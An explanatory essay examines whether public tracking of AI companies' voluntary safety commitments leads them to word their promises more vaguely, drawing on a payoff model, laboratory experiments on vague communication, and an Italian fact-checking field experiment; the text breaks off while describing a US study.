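# Does Public Monitoring Make Voluntary Safety Commitments Vaguer over Time?

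## Promises, trackers and what it means for wording to become vaguer

Voluntary safety commitments are public promises about a dangerous technology or practice that companies or governments make without being legally required to. In artificial intelligence they became common in 2023, when the White House obtained a set of them from leading companies and some of those companies began to publish their own policies on severe risks. Outside groups soon began recording who had promised what and whether they had done it. This monitoring might change the promises themselves if companies respond, over the years, by gradually adopting wording that outsiders cannot check.

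Vaguer wording would matter because a tracker (any body or project that publicly records, scores or checks voluntary safety commitments) needs promises specific enough to check. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that watches AI companies, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control" dangers, and had not done so. Anyone can test that complaint by looking for the assessments. Had OpenAI promised only to share safety information "as appropriate", the Midas Project would have had no complaint. If monitoring leads companies to replace specific promises with vague ones, a clean record will eventually be very weak evidence that a company acts safely.

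### What developers promise

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces AI companies' safety policies from version to version. It counts as a commitment any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may", so a commitment can be much weaker than the word suggests.

Voluntary commitments carry no penalty for failure. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that a company can sign and do nothing, do part of what it promised, or act in ways that no outsider can verify. They wanted to score sixteen companies on the eight White House promises, but the text gave no "decidable criteria" for whether a company had done enough, so they split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. One question repeated the wording of its promise, asking whether the company empowers its trust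 and safety teams, and it is hard to see how anyone could prove a "no".

A safety framework is a more elaborate commitment. It is a published policy in which a developer of the most capable ("frontier") AI models explains how it will test them for severe risks and what it will do if it finds any. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. METR counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

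Most frameworks rest on an if-then promise with three parts:

- The developer runs a test, for instance of how much a model helps someone trying to build a biological weapon.
- A threshold fixes the level of capability or risk that counts as dangerous.
- Crossing the threshold obliges the developer to act, by tightening security, adding safeguards or holding the model back.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two thresholds that developers apply in sequence. The first marks an ability that could enable extreme harm. The second determines whether the risk remaining after safeguards is low enough for release or further training. *AI companies' commitments*, from AI Lab Watch, a website that scores developers on safety, says the main attraction of promises in this form is that people who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree on what to do if the warning signs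 appear.

Each of the three parts can be specific or vague. A promise is specific when it names the actor, action, trigger, quantity or date that an outsider would need to check it. It is vague when so many actions would satisfy it that an outsider cannot tell whether the developer kept it. Much real wording falls between the two. Anthropic's 2025 framework had a threshold for models able to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It defined the people fairly well, giving an undergraduate science degree as an example, but "significantly" could mean almost anything.

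### Five changes that look alike

Accounts of companies retreating from their promises tend to treat several different events as one. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) uses "weaken" in its headline, which refers to how much the promises demand, and "quietly backed away" in its summary, which also implies that the companies didn't announce the change. Neither phrase shows whether the wording became vaguer.

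To see the differences, suppose a developer's framework contains this commitment: "Before release we will put every model through a 100-question test on biological weapons. If it answers more than 20 questions correctly, we will hold it back until outside experts confirm that our safeguards work." Five things could happen to this commitment.

| Change | The commitment afterwards | Can an outsider check it? | Does it demand less? |
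|---|---|---|---|
| Vaguer wording | "If testing raises serious concerns about biological weapons, we will take appropriate steps before release." | No | Impossible to tell |
| Weaker obligation | The original text, with 60 questions in place of 20 | As easily as before | Yes |
| Removal | No sentence on the subject | Nothing remains to check | Yes |
| Relocation | The original text, now in a separate compliance document or a list of recommendations to the industry | Yes, for a reader who finds it | Depends on the standing of the new document |
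| Silent change | Any of the above, while the developer's note on the new version mentions only "clearer processes" | Only by comparing the two versions | Depends on the change underneath |

Vaguer wording is often weaker, as people usually assume, since a company that wants more leeway generally wants it in order to do less. But it isn't necessarily weaker, because "serious concerns" could arise at 10 correct answers as well as at 60, and readers can't tell which from the text alone.

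Conversely, a weaker promise need not be vaguer, and this is easier to see. Suppose the developer rewrites its second sentence as: "If it answers more than 60 questions correctly, we will hold it back until our chief scientist signs a statement that the safeguards work, and we will publish the statement within 30 days." The threshold is now three times as high, and outside experts are no longer involved. But the new text specifies one identifiable person who must sign and a deadline for publication, and the old text had neither. The new promise is therefore easier for a tracker to check, although someone worried about biological weapons should prefer the old one.

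Silence, unlike the other four, concerns the developer's explanation of a change rather than the commitment itself. Some developers publish a changelog describing their revisions or a redline marking every edit, while others publish only a blog post or nothing. Zhu first asks whether a change is material, meaning that it alters the commitment's scope, threshold, actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. He then asks whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn of it. An account can also be partly silent, mentioning the type of commitment that changed but not the direction of the change. The Seoul signatories had promised public updates, with reasons, when their approaches changed, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier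 Safety Frameworks* that without a changelog and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer is adapting sensibly or lowering its standards.

The most detailed data don't distinguish vaguer commitments from weaker ones. Zhu codes a commitment as "weakened" if it comes to bind less on at least one dimension, and adds a flag if it also comes to bind more on another. In one of his examples, a developer replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and he codes that as a weakening. This is reasonable for his purpose of finding out whether developers disclose their changes, but it means that a count of weakened commitments can't be used as a count of vaguer ones.

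### Measuring vagueness

The quickest way to measure vagueness is to look at the verb. Zhu ranks verbs in four levels, from firmest to weakest. The first includes "must", "will" and "commit to", along with plain statements of practice such as "we test every model". The second includes "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", the third "may", "could" and "consider", and the fourth "recommend" and "encourage".

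Each step down makes a promise harder to break. A developer that says it "will" publish its test results breaks its promise if it doesn't. If it says it "intends to" publish them, it breaks its promise only if it never meant to, which outsiders can't see. If it says it "may" publish them, it keeps its promise whatever it does. In a real example from Zhu, one developer wrote that its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated through red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). In the next version, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

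Another measure is to check, yes or no, whether the sentence contains a number, a date, a named actor and a trigger. The original version of the invented commitment has a number, a trigger, a loose date ("before release") and a loosely identified actor ("outside experts"). Its vaguer replacement keeps the loose date but has nothing else an outsider could use.

The two measures have to be used together, because a promise can have a verb on the top rung of the ladder and almost no content, as in "We will take appropriate steps." Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use hedges (words or clauses that loosen an obligation), such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", even for actions as large as pausing development. Zhu decided against relying on the ladder alone because most of the material changes in his documents were changes of scope, actor or consequence. Connecting words can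 matter too. He treats a list that follows "including" as part of the promise, so dropping an item changes what the developer has committed to, but he treats a list that follows "for example" as only an illustration.

The checks measure whether outsiders can verify a promise, but not whether the promise is good. A threshold of 20 correct answers on a badly designed test is precise but nearly worthless, and a developer that deletes it may be improving its framework.

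### The trackers

AI Lab Watch is the oldest of the main trackers of AI commitments. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) describes it as an unfunded personal project. Others followed within months, and the trackers differ in what they record more than their shared label suggests.

| Tracker | What it records | When it began |
|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch | Percentage scores for what developers do about safety, plus a separate page listing their commitments | 30 April 2024 |
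| METR's comparison of frameworks | Which of nine common elements each framework contains, with excerpts and no scores | August 2024 |
| SaferAI's ratings | Scores for developers' risk management | Between May 2024 and July 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index | Grades for developers' safety practices well beyond their frameworks | December 2024 |
| The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker | Letter grades for how far the sixteen Seoul signatories produced the policies they had promised | February 2025 |
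| The Midas Project's Watchtower | A log of edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones, and of apparent violations | By July 2025 |

SaferAI, a nonprofit, planned to launch its ratings in April 2024, but a commenter on *Introducing AI Lab Watch* noted that nothing had appeared. The Seoul companies had until 10 February 2025 to publish their policies. The Midas Project (2025) announced its grades on 19 February, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, also places the tracker after the deadline. In September 2025, Stein-Perlman posted a notice that he was no longer maintaining AI Lab Watch.

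Trackers create different incentives depending on what they record. SaferAI's 2025 assessment scores the text of a framework against 65 criteria, so a developer that deletes a number or a named committee can expect a lower mark. Watchtower also compares the text with what the company does, so including a number gives the Midas Project a way to show that the company missed it. A developer could sensibly respond to SaferAI by writing more precisely and to Watchtower by writing less precisely, a difference that is lost when monitoring is treated as a single force.

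Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in late 2023, before any tracker in the table existed. Nearly every other developer wrote its first framework after tracking had begun, so there is very little text from before tracking to use as a comparison.

### The monitoring hypothesis and its rivals

The monitoring hypothesis is that tracking promises makes them vaguer. A tracker can catch a company breaking a promise only if the promise is specific, so a company that expects scrutiny has a reason to make its promises vague. If the hypothesis is right, commitments should lose numbers, dates and names after tracking begins. The clauses that trackers check should lose more of these details than the clauses they ignore, and closely watched companies should change their wording more than obscure ones. Promises that become less demanding but keep their numbers would not support the hypothesis.

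Stelling and colleagues suggest that public assessment may make commitments more precise. Companies care about their standing with recruits and regulators, so low marks may push them to improve. One company's precise promise also weakens its competitors' claim that precision is impractical.

Several other forces could loosen the wording with no tracker involved:

- Competition may do it, because, as Gallagher (2026), in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues, a company that slows down loses ground to those that don't, and the pressure grows with the commercial stakes.
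- Developers may simply be learning, and the Frontier Model Forum expects frameworks to change as understanding of the risks improves.
- Nearness to a threshold raises the price of a promise, and Gallagher cites Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, on the pressure to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities.
- Legal liability gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its framework thin once a law punishes the company for breaking it.
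- Politics may have changed what governments want to hear, as when Vice President JD Vance, in a speech that Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris in February 2025.

Liability is the hardest of these to separate from monitoring. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish frameworks and comply with them, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI in September 2026 was therefore also an allegation that the company may have broken the law. Two years earlier, the same finding would have caused OpenAI some embarrassment. A company that made its framework vaguer in 2026 could have been responding to trackers, the prospect of fines or both. Revisions from before the law are therefore cleaner evidence about the effect of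 monitoring alone.

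## Why a watched speaker might choose vague words: models and laboratory games

The monitoring hypothesis assumes that a company gains from vague wording when it expects outsiders to check its promises. A small model illustrates when that would be true. Its numbers are invented, since nobody has measured these quantities for a real developer.

### A model of a monitored promise

Suppose a developer is deciding how to word a promise about risk assessments. Let w stand for the promise's width, meaning the range of conduct that would satisfy it. "We will publish a risk assessment within 30 days of every release" is narrow. "We aim to publish one around the time of major releases" is wider, and "We will share safety information as appropriate" is so wide that almost anything would do. Four other quantities matter:

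- B(w) is the credit the developer gets from customers, recruits and governments for making the promise. It falls as w grows, because people value a loose promise less.
- q(w) is the probability that the developer ends up breaking the promise. It also falls as w grows.
- m is the probability that someone detects a breach, which trackers raise.
- F is the penalty for a detected breach, in money or reputation.

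The developer's expected payoff is the credit minus the expected penalty:

U(w) = B(w) − m F q(w)

Take a narrow promise n and a wide promise v. The advantage of choosing the wide one is

U(v) − U(n) = m F [q(n) − q(v)] − [B(n) − B(v)]

The first bracket is positive because the narrow promise is easier to break, so this bracket's contribution grows with m. The second bracket is the credit lost by being vague, and monitoring doesn't affect it. If nothing else changes, more monitoring can therefore only push the developer towards the wider promise.

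With F set at 20, the three wordings compare like this:

| Wording | Credit | Chance of breach | Payoff at m = 0.2 | Payoff at m = 0.8 | Payoff at m = 0.8 if trackers also mark down loose wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 10 | 0.40 | 8.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Hedged | 7 | 0.15 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Vague | 4 | 0.02 | 3.9 | 3.7 | −0.3 |

When detection is unlikely, the precise promise has the highest payoff by a wide margin. The hedged promise does better once the probability of detection, m, passes 0.6, and at 0.8 its payoff is a full point higher. At this penalty, the vaguest promise never has the highest payoff, even if detection is certain. It does under a heavier penalty. When the penalty, F, is 40 and m is 0.8, the payoffs are −2.8 for the precise promise, 2.2 for the hedged one and 3.4 for the vaguest.

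The chance of detection and the penalty appear in the formula only as a product. A tracker that doubles the chance of detection therefore has the same effect on the wording as a law that doubles the fine, and a reader cannot tell from the text alone which of them caused a change.

The last column adds a tracker that, like SaferAI, scores the text itself. It subtracts 2 points for hedging and 4 for vagueness, which again leaves the precise promise with the highest total.

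A developer can also respond by behaving better. Suppose it could cut its chance of breaking the precise promise from 0.4 to 0.1 by giving up 3 points in staff time and delayed releases. At m = 0.2, this would lower its payoff from 8.4 to 6.6, so it wouldn't make the improvement. At m = 0.8, the payoff would be 5.4, which beats every other option in that column. If the same improvement took 4 points, the payoff would be 4.4 and the developer would hedge instead. Monitoring could therefore improve conduct on promises that are easier to keep while loosening the wording of harder ones in the same document.

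### Speakers who know that someone is watching

*What happens in vagueness* (2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to switching detection on and off. Participants played a game in which a "schemer" and an "accomplice" could coordinate to take money from a "mark". When a "cop" was watching, schemers were more likely to send the accomplice a vague message, "Some things are better left unsaid". In a second experiment, schemers wrote their own messages, which were also vaguer when the cop was watching. The vague messages still usually recruited the accomplice.

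This is direct evidence that being watched can make people vaguer. But the schemers had an easier task than a company does, because an accomplice who wants the money has a strong reason to work out what a hint means. In the model's terms, B hardly fell as w grew. The public has no similar reason to read a vague safety promise generously.

An older theory explains why a hint works in such a setting. In *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, Lee and Pinker (2010) describe a driver who wants to bribe a police officer but doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt. A corrupt officer will accept a veiled offer, and an honest one can't prove that the driver made it. Lee and Pinker used a questionnaire, completed by 114 people, to test the rival explanation that indirectness is just extra politeness. Respondents expected a speaker making a more demanding request for help at work to be more polite but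 no less direct. They did expect indirect speech for bribes, threats and sexual advances, where the speaker might have misjudged the listener. Because respondents were judging fictional characters, the results show what people find natural, not what they would do with money at stake.

Lee and Pinker add that a veiled request can be useful even when everyone sees through it, because it stops suspicion from becoming common knowledge. This applies quite well to tracking. Everyone in the field may suspect that "as appropriate" means "if convenient", but a tracker needs a breach it can record.

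Fear of looking dishonest may be enough to make a speaker vague, even when no one could prove a lie. Sun and Papadokonstantaki (2023), in *Lying Aversion and Vague Communication*, had 231 students play a cheating game online. Each student saw a random number from 1 to 10 and reported it, earning $0.50 per point. In one round they could report only a single number. In another they could tick several, and the computer chose one of these at random to set their payment. A student who had drawn 3 could tick 3, 8, 9 and 10, which included the true number but paid $3.75 on average, compared with $1.50 for reporting 3 alone.

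Some students kept their cameras on, and the experimenter knew what each of them had reported. Others kept their cameras off and used screen names that the experimenter could not trace. These anonymous students were in two groups, and in one group the software also recorded the number each student had actually seen.

| | Identifiable | Anonymous, true number hidden | Anonymous, true number recorded |
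|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 79 | 55 | 97 |
| Share ticking several numbers when allowed | 74.7% | 50.9% | 48.4% |
| Average report, one number only | 7.00 | 8.16 | 7.62 |
| Average report, several allowed | 8.28 | 8.49 | 8.13 |

The first two groups give the cleanest comparison because the experimenter could not see the true number in either. Identifiable students were much more likely to be vague than anonymous ones. They also claimed less when they had to name one number, but when they could be vague, most of that difference disappeared and the rest was not statistically significant. Being vague seems to have let them keep money they would otherwise have given up to look honest.

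The identifiable students were also vague in a less obvious way. About half of their vague reports were unbroken runs of numbers, compared with roughly a third in the anonymous groups. Ticking everything from 3 to 10 could pass for real uncertainty, while ticking only 3 and 10 looks evasive.

The lack of random assignment weakens the comparison between identifiable and anonymous students. Students chose their own time slots, the researchers used the anonymous version for larger sessions, and the sessions ran at different times between 2020 and 2023. The experimenter also could not catch an identifiable student in a lie, so the result is about reputation, whereas companies watched by trackers risk both embarrassment and proof that they broke a commitment.

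A repeated game gave a less encouraging result about whether scrutiny produces honesty. In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Tergiman and Villeval (2021) let uninformed players detect some lies afterwards but not others. When players could build a reputation, they replaced detectable lies with deniable ones. A deniable lie need not be vague, but this substitution matches the monitoring hypothesis that speakers shift to claims that can't be checked.

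### What vague words cost the speaker

In the model, a vague promise earns 4 points of credit and a precise one earns 10. If audiences didn't notice the difference, companies would have no reason to be precise even without trackers. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) measured how far people see through vague statements in an experiment where 158 participants in Munich played 15 rounds in pairs.

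In each round a sender privately saw a number from 0 to 5, and a receiver tried to guess it. The sender earned more if the guess was high, and the receiver earned more if it was accurate. Senders could stay silent but could not lie. If they did send a message, the "flexible" rules let them state any range that contained the number, while the "precise" rules required the exact number.

A sender holding a 2 does best under the flexible rules by saying "2 to 5". A sophisticated receiver reasons that anyone with a 3 would have said "3 to 5", and so guesses 2. A naive receiver guesses the middle of the range, 3.5. Both kinds of receiver took part in Munich, and 57% were classed as sophisticated. When senders were vague or silent under the flexible rules, the true number lay on average 13% of the way up the possible range, and receivers guessed about 25%. Vagueness therefore misled receivers, but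 much less than it would have if they had all been naive.

Receivers also improved, because the experimenters revealed the true number after every round. Their average guess in these cases fell from 32% of the way up the range in the first five rounds to 19% in the last five. Readers of safety frameworks seldom get such feedback, except from trackers. A tracker that shows the public what a developer's vague promises turned out to mean would lower the credit the public gives the next one. In the model, this would reduce B(w) for wide promises and push the developer towards precision.

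When the experiment required senders to be precise, they disclosed something 51.5% of the time, compared with 75% under the flexible rules. The same can happen in the model. With F at 40 and m at 0.8, a developer that had to make a precise promise would expect to lose 2.8 points, so it would do better to promise nothing.

Despite the extra silence, precision probably left receivers better informed. Naive receivers' guesses were about 0.25 points closer to the truth. Across all receivers the gain was 0.06 points, which is not statistically significant. Excluding the 30% of exchanges in which the sender departed from the theory's predictions, for example by hiding a 5, raises the gain to 0.16 points and makes it significant. Deversi and colleagues argue that professional communicators rarely make such mistakes. That is plausible for a company with a legal department, but they chose this comparison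 after seeing the overall result, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

### Enforcement, lies and noise

More enforcement doesn't always make statements vaguer. Drugov and Troya-Martinez (2018), in *Vague lies and lax standards of proof*, model a seller who advises customers and chooses both the bias of the advice (how far it overstates the product's value on average) and its noise (how imprecise it is). Some customers correct for the bias they expect, and others believe whatever they hear.

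An authority then investigates in three steps:

1. It samples a number of customers and compares what each one heard with what each one found after buying.
2. It averages the gaps, and convicts the seller if the average is too large to put down to chance.
3. It imposes a fine equal to its estimate of the bias.

Adding noise to advice is legal in itself, and it makes bias harder to establish, so conviction becomes less likely. But if the authority does convict a noisy seller, its estimate of the bias tends to be large, and so is the fine. The expected fine therefore falls at first as noise increases, and then rises. The amount of noise that minimizes the expected fine grows with the bias, so a seller who exaggerates more also adds more noise.

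In the model, lies and vagueness both increase when the authority demands stronger evidence. If a quarter of the customers are credulous, its formulas imply that cutting the accepted risk of a false conviction from 10% to 5% makes advice about 45% more biased and nearly twice as noisy. Surveying four times as many customers halves the bias but doesn't change the noise, while heavier fines reduce both.

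This seems to contradict the model of the monitored promise, where raising either detection or the penalty favours vaguer words. But noise eventually leads to bigger fines for the seller, while a vague safety promise usually brings no such penalty. If nobody can say what "as appropriate" required, a tracker will probably record no breach at all, rather than an enormous one. The seller is more like a developer facing a tracker that marks down loose text.

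The checker's definition of an offence also matters. *Truth and Deception* (2026) models a sender who dislikes both deceiving and lying, which it defines as saying something literally untrue. A stronger dislike of lying makes the sender's messages less biased but noisier, so the listener gets a less precise idea of the truth. A stronger dislike of deceiving has the opposite effect on communication. On this account, a tracker that checks whether sentences are literally true would encourage vagueness, while one that checks whether a reasonable reader was misled would discourage it.

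### Vague words with no watcher

Speakers can become vaguer even if nobody is checking. Blume and Board (2008), in *Intentional Vagueness*, study a speaker who wants the listener to act as if things were better than they are, and whose messages always reach the listener with some random error. In one of their examples, a speaker with bad news would inform the listener best by sending 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, but sends 0.26, which is easier to confuse with good news. In the equilibria they treat as stable, this deliberate vagueness increases as the two sides' interests diverge. A developer whose commercial interests diverge from the public's could therefore make its wording vaguer even if nobody is tracking its commitments.

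Vagueness can also improve communication. Forty-two students at Clemson University played a game in which the sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and wanted the receiver to act as if it were higher. These senders, unlike those in Munich, could lie, and when limited to precise messages, they sent true ones just 15% of the time. When the experimenter added three ranges, such as "1, 2, or 3", senders used them 45% of the time, and more than half of these vague messages were true. The average gap between message and truth fell from 1.52 to 1.22, and receivers trusted the messages more.

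Many of the students apparently disliked lying, but not enough to give up the money they would lose by stating the precise truth. A range let them exaggerate without lying. Because senders with lower numbers could now use ranges instead of precise messages, a sender who named a high number was more believable than before. Sun and Papadokonstantaki saw vagueness replace some lying in the group whose true numbers they recorded, where 43% of students lied when they could report only one number and 31% when they could tick several.

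The results from Munich and Clemson conflict less once we consider what speakers would have done instead of being vague. Banning vagueness probably helped in Munich, where the alternative was a precise truth or silence, while allowing it helped at Clemson, where the alternative was often a precise lie. For safety promises, then, it matters what a developer would write if it could not hedge. A precise promise it intends to keep would be an improvement, but one it expects to break would be worse than an honest "we aim to".

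Vague wording can also have an innocent purpose, which is to keep a plan flexible. Yu and Thompson, in *Adaptive use of vagueness to coordinate joint action*, asked people to choose between specific and vague plans for a shared task. "You take the bedrooms, I'll do the kitchen" is usually more helpful than "Let's share the load", but not in a house with twelve bedrooms. Participants chose vague plans selectively, when flexibility was more useful than the certainty of a specific but bad plan. A developer that doesn't know which tests will be meaningful in two years is in a similar position, and its wording could become vaguer as it discovers how little it knows.

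### From single messages to promises revised over years

In the cheating and disclosure games, speakers describe a number they have already drawn and can't change, so they can avoid revealing an unwelcome number only by being vague, lying or staying silent. A developer writing a safety framework can also change what it does. These experiments may therefore overstate how often scrutiny would lead to vaguer wording instead of better conduct.

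A speaker in a one-off game also has no earlier version to explain. When a developer loosens a promise, a tracker can publish the old and new texts side by side. In the illustrative model, hedging scores one point more than precision at m = 0.8. If the embarrassment of a visible retreat outweighs that point, the developer will keep its precise wording. It might still hedge every new promise, and it would have a reason to weaken old ones without announcing it. Monitoring could therefore produce precise old clauses and vague new ones, a pattern that no single-message experiment could reveal.

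The cop in the laboratory is either present or absent, and a rise in m from 0.2 to 0.8 produces one step towards vagueness, after which the wording should stay the same. Wording that gets vaguer each year needs a cause that keeps changing. Trackers might keep getting better at detection, but the risk of breaking the promise could also grow as a developer's models approach its thresholds. With m fixed at 0.5 and a 0.4 chance of breaking the promise, the precise promise scores 6 points and the hedged one 5.5. If that chance rises to 0.5, the precise promise drops to 5 points and the hedged one becomes the better choice, even though monitoring has not changed.

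Finally, the participants were individuals, often students, playing for small sums, and some were plainly uncomfortable about lying. The committees and lawyers who write safety frameworks may feel less guilt and be better at finding deniable words, which would make the laboratory results an underestimate. But they also answer to colleagues, investors and governments for years afterwards, which could have the opposite effect. Closer evidence has to come from people with public reputations who keep speaking after someone has checked their statements, such as the Italian politicians in a field experiment on fact-checking.

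## What Italian politicians did after being fact-checked

In 2021 Pagella Politica, Italy's leading political fact-checking organisation, let three economists randomly choose which politicians it would publicly correct. In *Fact-Checking Politicians*, Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026) followed 55 mid-rank members of parliament for sixteen weeks and compared the ten chosen for correction with the rest. The study is the best field evidence on whether people with public reputations become harder to fact-check after someone catches them in a false claim.

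### How the lottery worked

Fact-checkers usually choose newsworthy claims. A politician they correct may be in the middle of a controversy and about to change tone anyway, so an ordinary before-and-after comparison would mislead. Pagella Politica therefore agreed to check nobody in the sample except the politicians the researchers drew. In each of ten weeks, the procedure had five steps:

1. The researchers collected every statement by the 55 politicians that Italy's main news agencies had reported.
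2. A machine-learning classifier picked out the verifiable ones, meaning those that rested on facts or numbers.
3. Pagella Politica identified which of these were incorrect.
4. The researchers randomly drew one politician who had made an incorrect statement the week before, and then one of that politician's incorrect statements.
5. Pagella Politica published its verdict on Monday and tagged the politician in two tweets.

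No politician could be selected for a fact-check more than once. The researchers also ran video advertisements about each fact-check in the two postcodes around parliament, so that the other politicians would know about it.

In slides for an earlier version, Mattozzi and colleagues cite a member named Rampelli, who said the Alitalia brand was worth a billion euros. Pagella Politica found estimates of 50 to 70 million and rated the claim mostly false. A day earlier he had called most of the government's covid measures ineffective for health and "deadly for our economy", a claim that counted as unverifiable.

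"Unverifiable" is a broader category than "vague". For example, it included a fairly specific proposal to scrap employers' contributions for new workers for two or more years. So a politician could move from verifiable to unverifiable statements by offering more opinions and proposals, without hedging.

The fact-checks came in different weeks, so a simple comparison would sometimes use politicians whom Pagella Politica had already corrected as the baseline for later ones. To avoid this, the researchers built a separate dataset for each fact-check, containing the corrected politician and only those colleagues who had not yet had a correction. They then stacked the ten datasets and estimated

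Y = βD + politician's usual level + that week's usual level + error

Here Y is the number of incorrect statements a politician makes in a week. D is 1 for the corrected politician from the fact-check onwards, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a corrected politician goes from 3 incorrect statements a week to 1, while the others go from 2 to 1.5. The estimated effect, β, is −2 − (−0.5) = −1.5.

### Fewer falsehoods and less talk

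| Weekly outcome | Average before the fact-check | Estimated change | Statistical strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect statements | 0.67 | −0.38 | Significant at 5% |
| All statements | 52.2 | −6.5 | Significant only at 10% |
| Correct statements | 1.07 | −0.04 | Not significant |
| Verifiable statements, correct or not | 1.73 | −0.42 | Not significant |
| Chance of making any verifiable statement | 63% | −15 points | Significant only at 15% |

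The number of incorrect statements fell by more than half, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks. The total number of statements fell by roughly one in eight, or about a seventh of a standard deviation. There was no detectable rise in correct statements, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a gain or loss of about half their usual number.

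Some of the fall in incorrect statements would have happened without a fact-check. Politicians entered the draw only after a week in which they had said something false, and people tend to do better after an unusually bad week. To test for this, Mattozzi and colleagues pretended that Pagella Politica had corrected other politicians in the draw, and repeated the exercise with 1,100 different combinations. These politicians also made fewer incorrect statements afterwards, but the fall was on average less than half as large as among those it really corrected, and no combination produced as large a fall as the real one. When the researchers compared corrected politicians only with others in the same draw, the effect shrank from 0.38 to 0.27 incorrect statements a week. So the effect looks real, but it is probably closer to a fifth of a standard deviation than a quarter.

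### Did they become vaguer?

Mattozzi and colleagues also report that the unverifiable share of politicians' statements grew. They conclude that corrected politicians tended to replace incorrect statements with unverifiable ones or with silence, and may have made their language more ambiguous to escape scrutiny. This finding is the closest to the monitoring hypothesis, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence on falsehoods. The drop in the number of verifiable statements could easily be due to chance, and the drop in the probability of making any verifiable statement is only marginally significant.

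The share of the ten politicians' statements that were unverifiable also appears to have risen only slightly. It was about 96.7% before the fact-checks, and applying the estimated changes to the averages gives about 97.1% afterwards. The number of unverifiable statements fell by about six a week because the politicians were saying less overall. The share can rise without anyone choosing vaguer words. If the politicians had made 0.38 fewer false claims a week and changed nothing else, it would have risen to about 97.4%.

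A pilot study in autumn 2020 gives the hypothesis more support. According to the slides by Mattozzi and colleagues, verifiable statements fell by 0.8 a week from an average of 1.87, a statistically significant drop. Incorrect statements accounted for only half of this, so the politicians must also have made fewer correct ones, as we would expect if they were avoiding checkable claims in general. But the drop was smaller and only marginally significant after adjusting for how much they talked, and the main experiment found no clear loss of correct statements.

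Guriev (2023), in a discussion also titled *Fact-Checking Politicians*, called an earlier version "very convincing" but asked whether the effect would survive once politicians had read the paper, especially given its results on ambiguity. Presumably, he worried that they could learn from it how to avoid a correction. He also thought the standard errors in the analysis of persistence were too small. The 2026 version uses more cautious standard errors in its main tables than the earlier slides did, which left the result on falsehoods intact but weakened the others. The fall in total statements had been significant at the 5% level and is now significant only at 10%, while the fall in the chance of making any verifiable statement went from significant at 10% to significant only at 15%.

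### Why a correction changed anything

That the corrected politicians responded at all is slightly puzzling, since their colleagues could expect a fact-check too. Mattozzi and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that each further correction harms a politician more than the last. Voters may lose patience, party leaders may hesitate to promote someone with a record of false claims, or the politician's self-image may suffer.

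Their main evidence is that politicians who had received another negative fact-check in the previous year cut their incorrect statements by 0.36 of a standard deviation, compared with 0.22 for the rest. But only two of the ten politicians had received one, so this evidence is very weak. The earlier slides instead compare the seven politicians whom Pagella Politica had checked before with the three it hadn't. The seven made 0.47 fewer incorrect statements a week, and the three made 0.13 fewer. Both groups cut their incorrect statements by between half and two-thirds, which gives little sign that repeated fact-checks deter politicians more.

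The evidence against the rival explanations is somewhat stronger. If corrected politicians had only become more aware of fact-checking, the advertisements should also have affected their colleagues, and politicians whose videos got more attention should have responded more. Neither pattern clearly appeared. The researchers also found no change among party colleagues. Guriev had suggested looking at politicians who worked on similar issues, and the 2026 version includes a test of members who sat on the same parliamentary committees, which also showed no effect.

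Another possible explanation is that politicians made honest mistakes out of carelessness, and a correction taught them to prepare better. Mattozzi and colleagues reject this because correct statements did not increase and because politicians with a recent correction still responded to a new one. They also doubt that a correction made politicians expect another soon, because only 11 of the 55 had ever received more than one and the median gap between corrections was 98 days. Some politicians may still have feared another correction, however unreasonable that was, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot formally test this.

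If rising penalties are the right explanation, a developer that trackers have already caught breaking a commitment has more to lose from the next finding than one with a clean record. In the model of promise width, this would be a higher penalty and the same chance of detection.

### Where fact-checkers were already at work

Pagella Politica had been checking politicians since 2012, so all 55 already risked being corrected. Mattozzi and colleagues stress that they measure the effect of receiving a correction where fact-checking already exists, not the effect of having fact-checking at all. The experiment therefore could not detect whether Italian politicians became vaguer when Pagella Politica first appeared. The equivalent for AI would be a tracker reporting one developer's breach while continuing to watch the others, rather than the arrival of the first tracker.

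An older American experiment has the same limit. Nyhan and Reifler (2014), in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, randomly divided 1,169 state legislators into three groups before the November 2012 election. The legislators came from nine states where PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, had a local affiliate. One group received three letters about the damage a bad rating could do to their reputations and election prospects, with examples of PolitiFact's worst rating, "pants on fire". Another group received letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, and the third received none.

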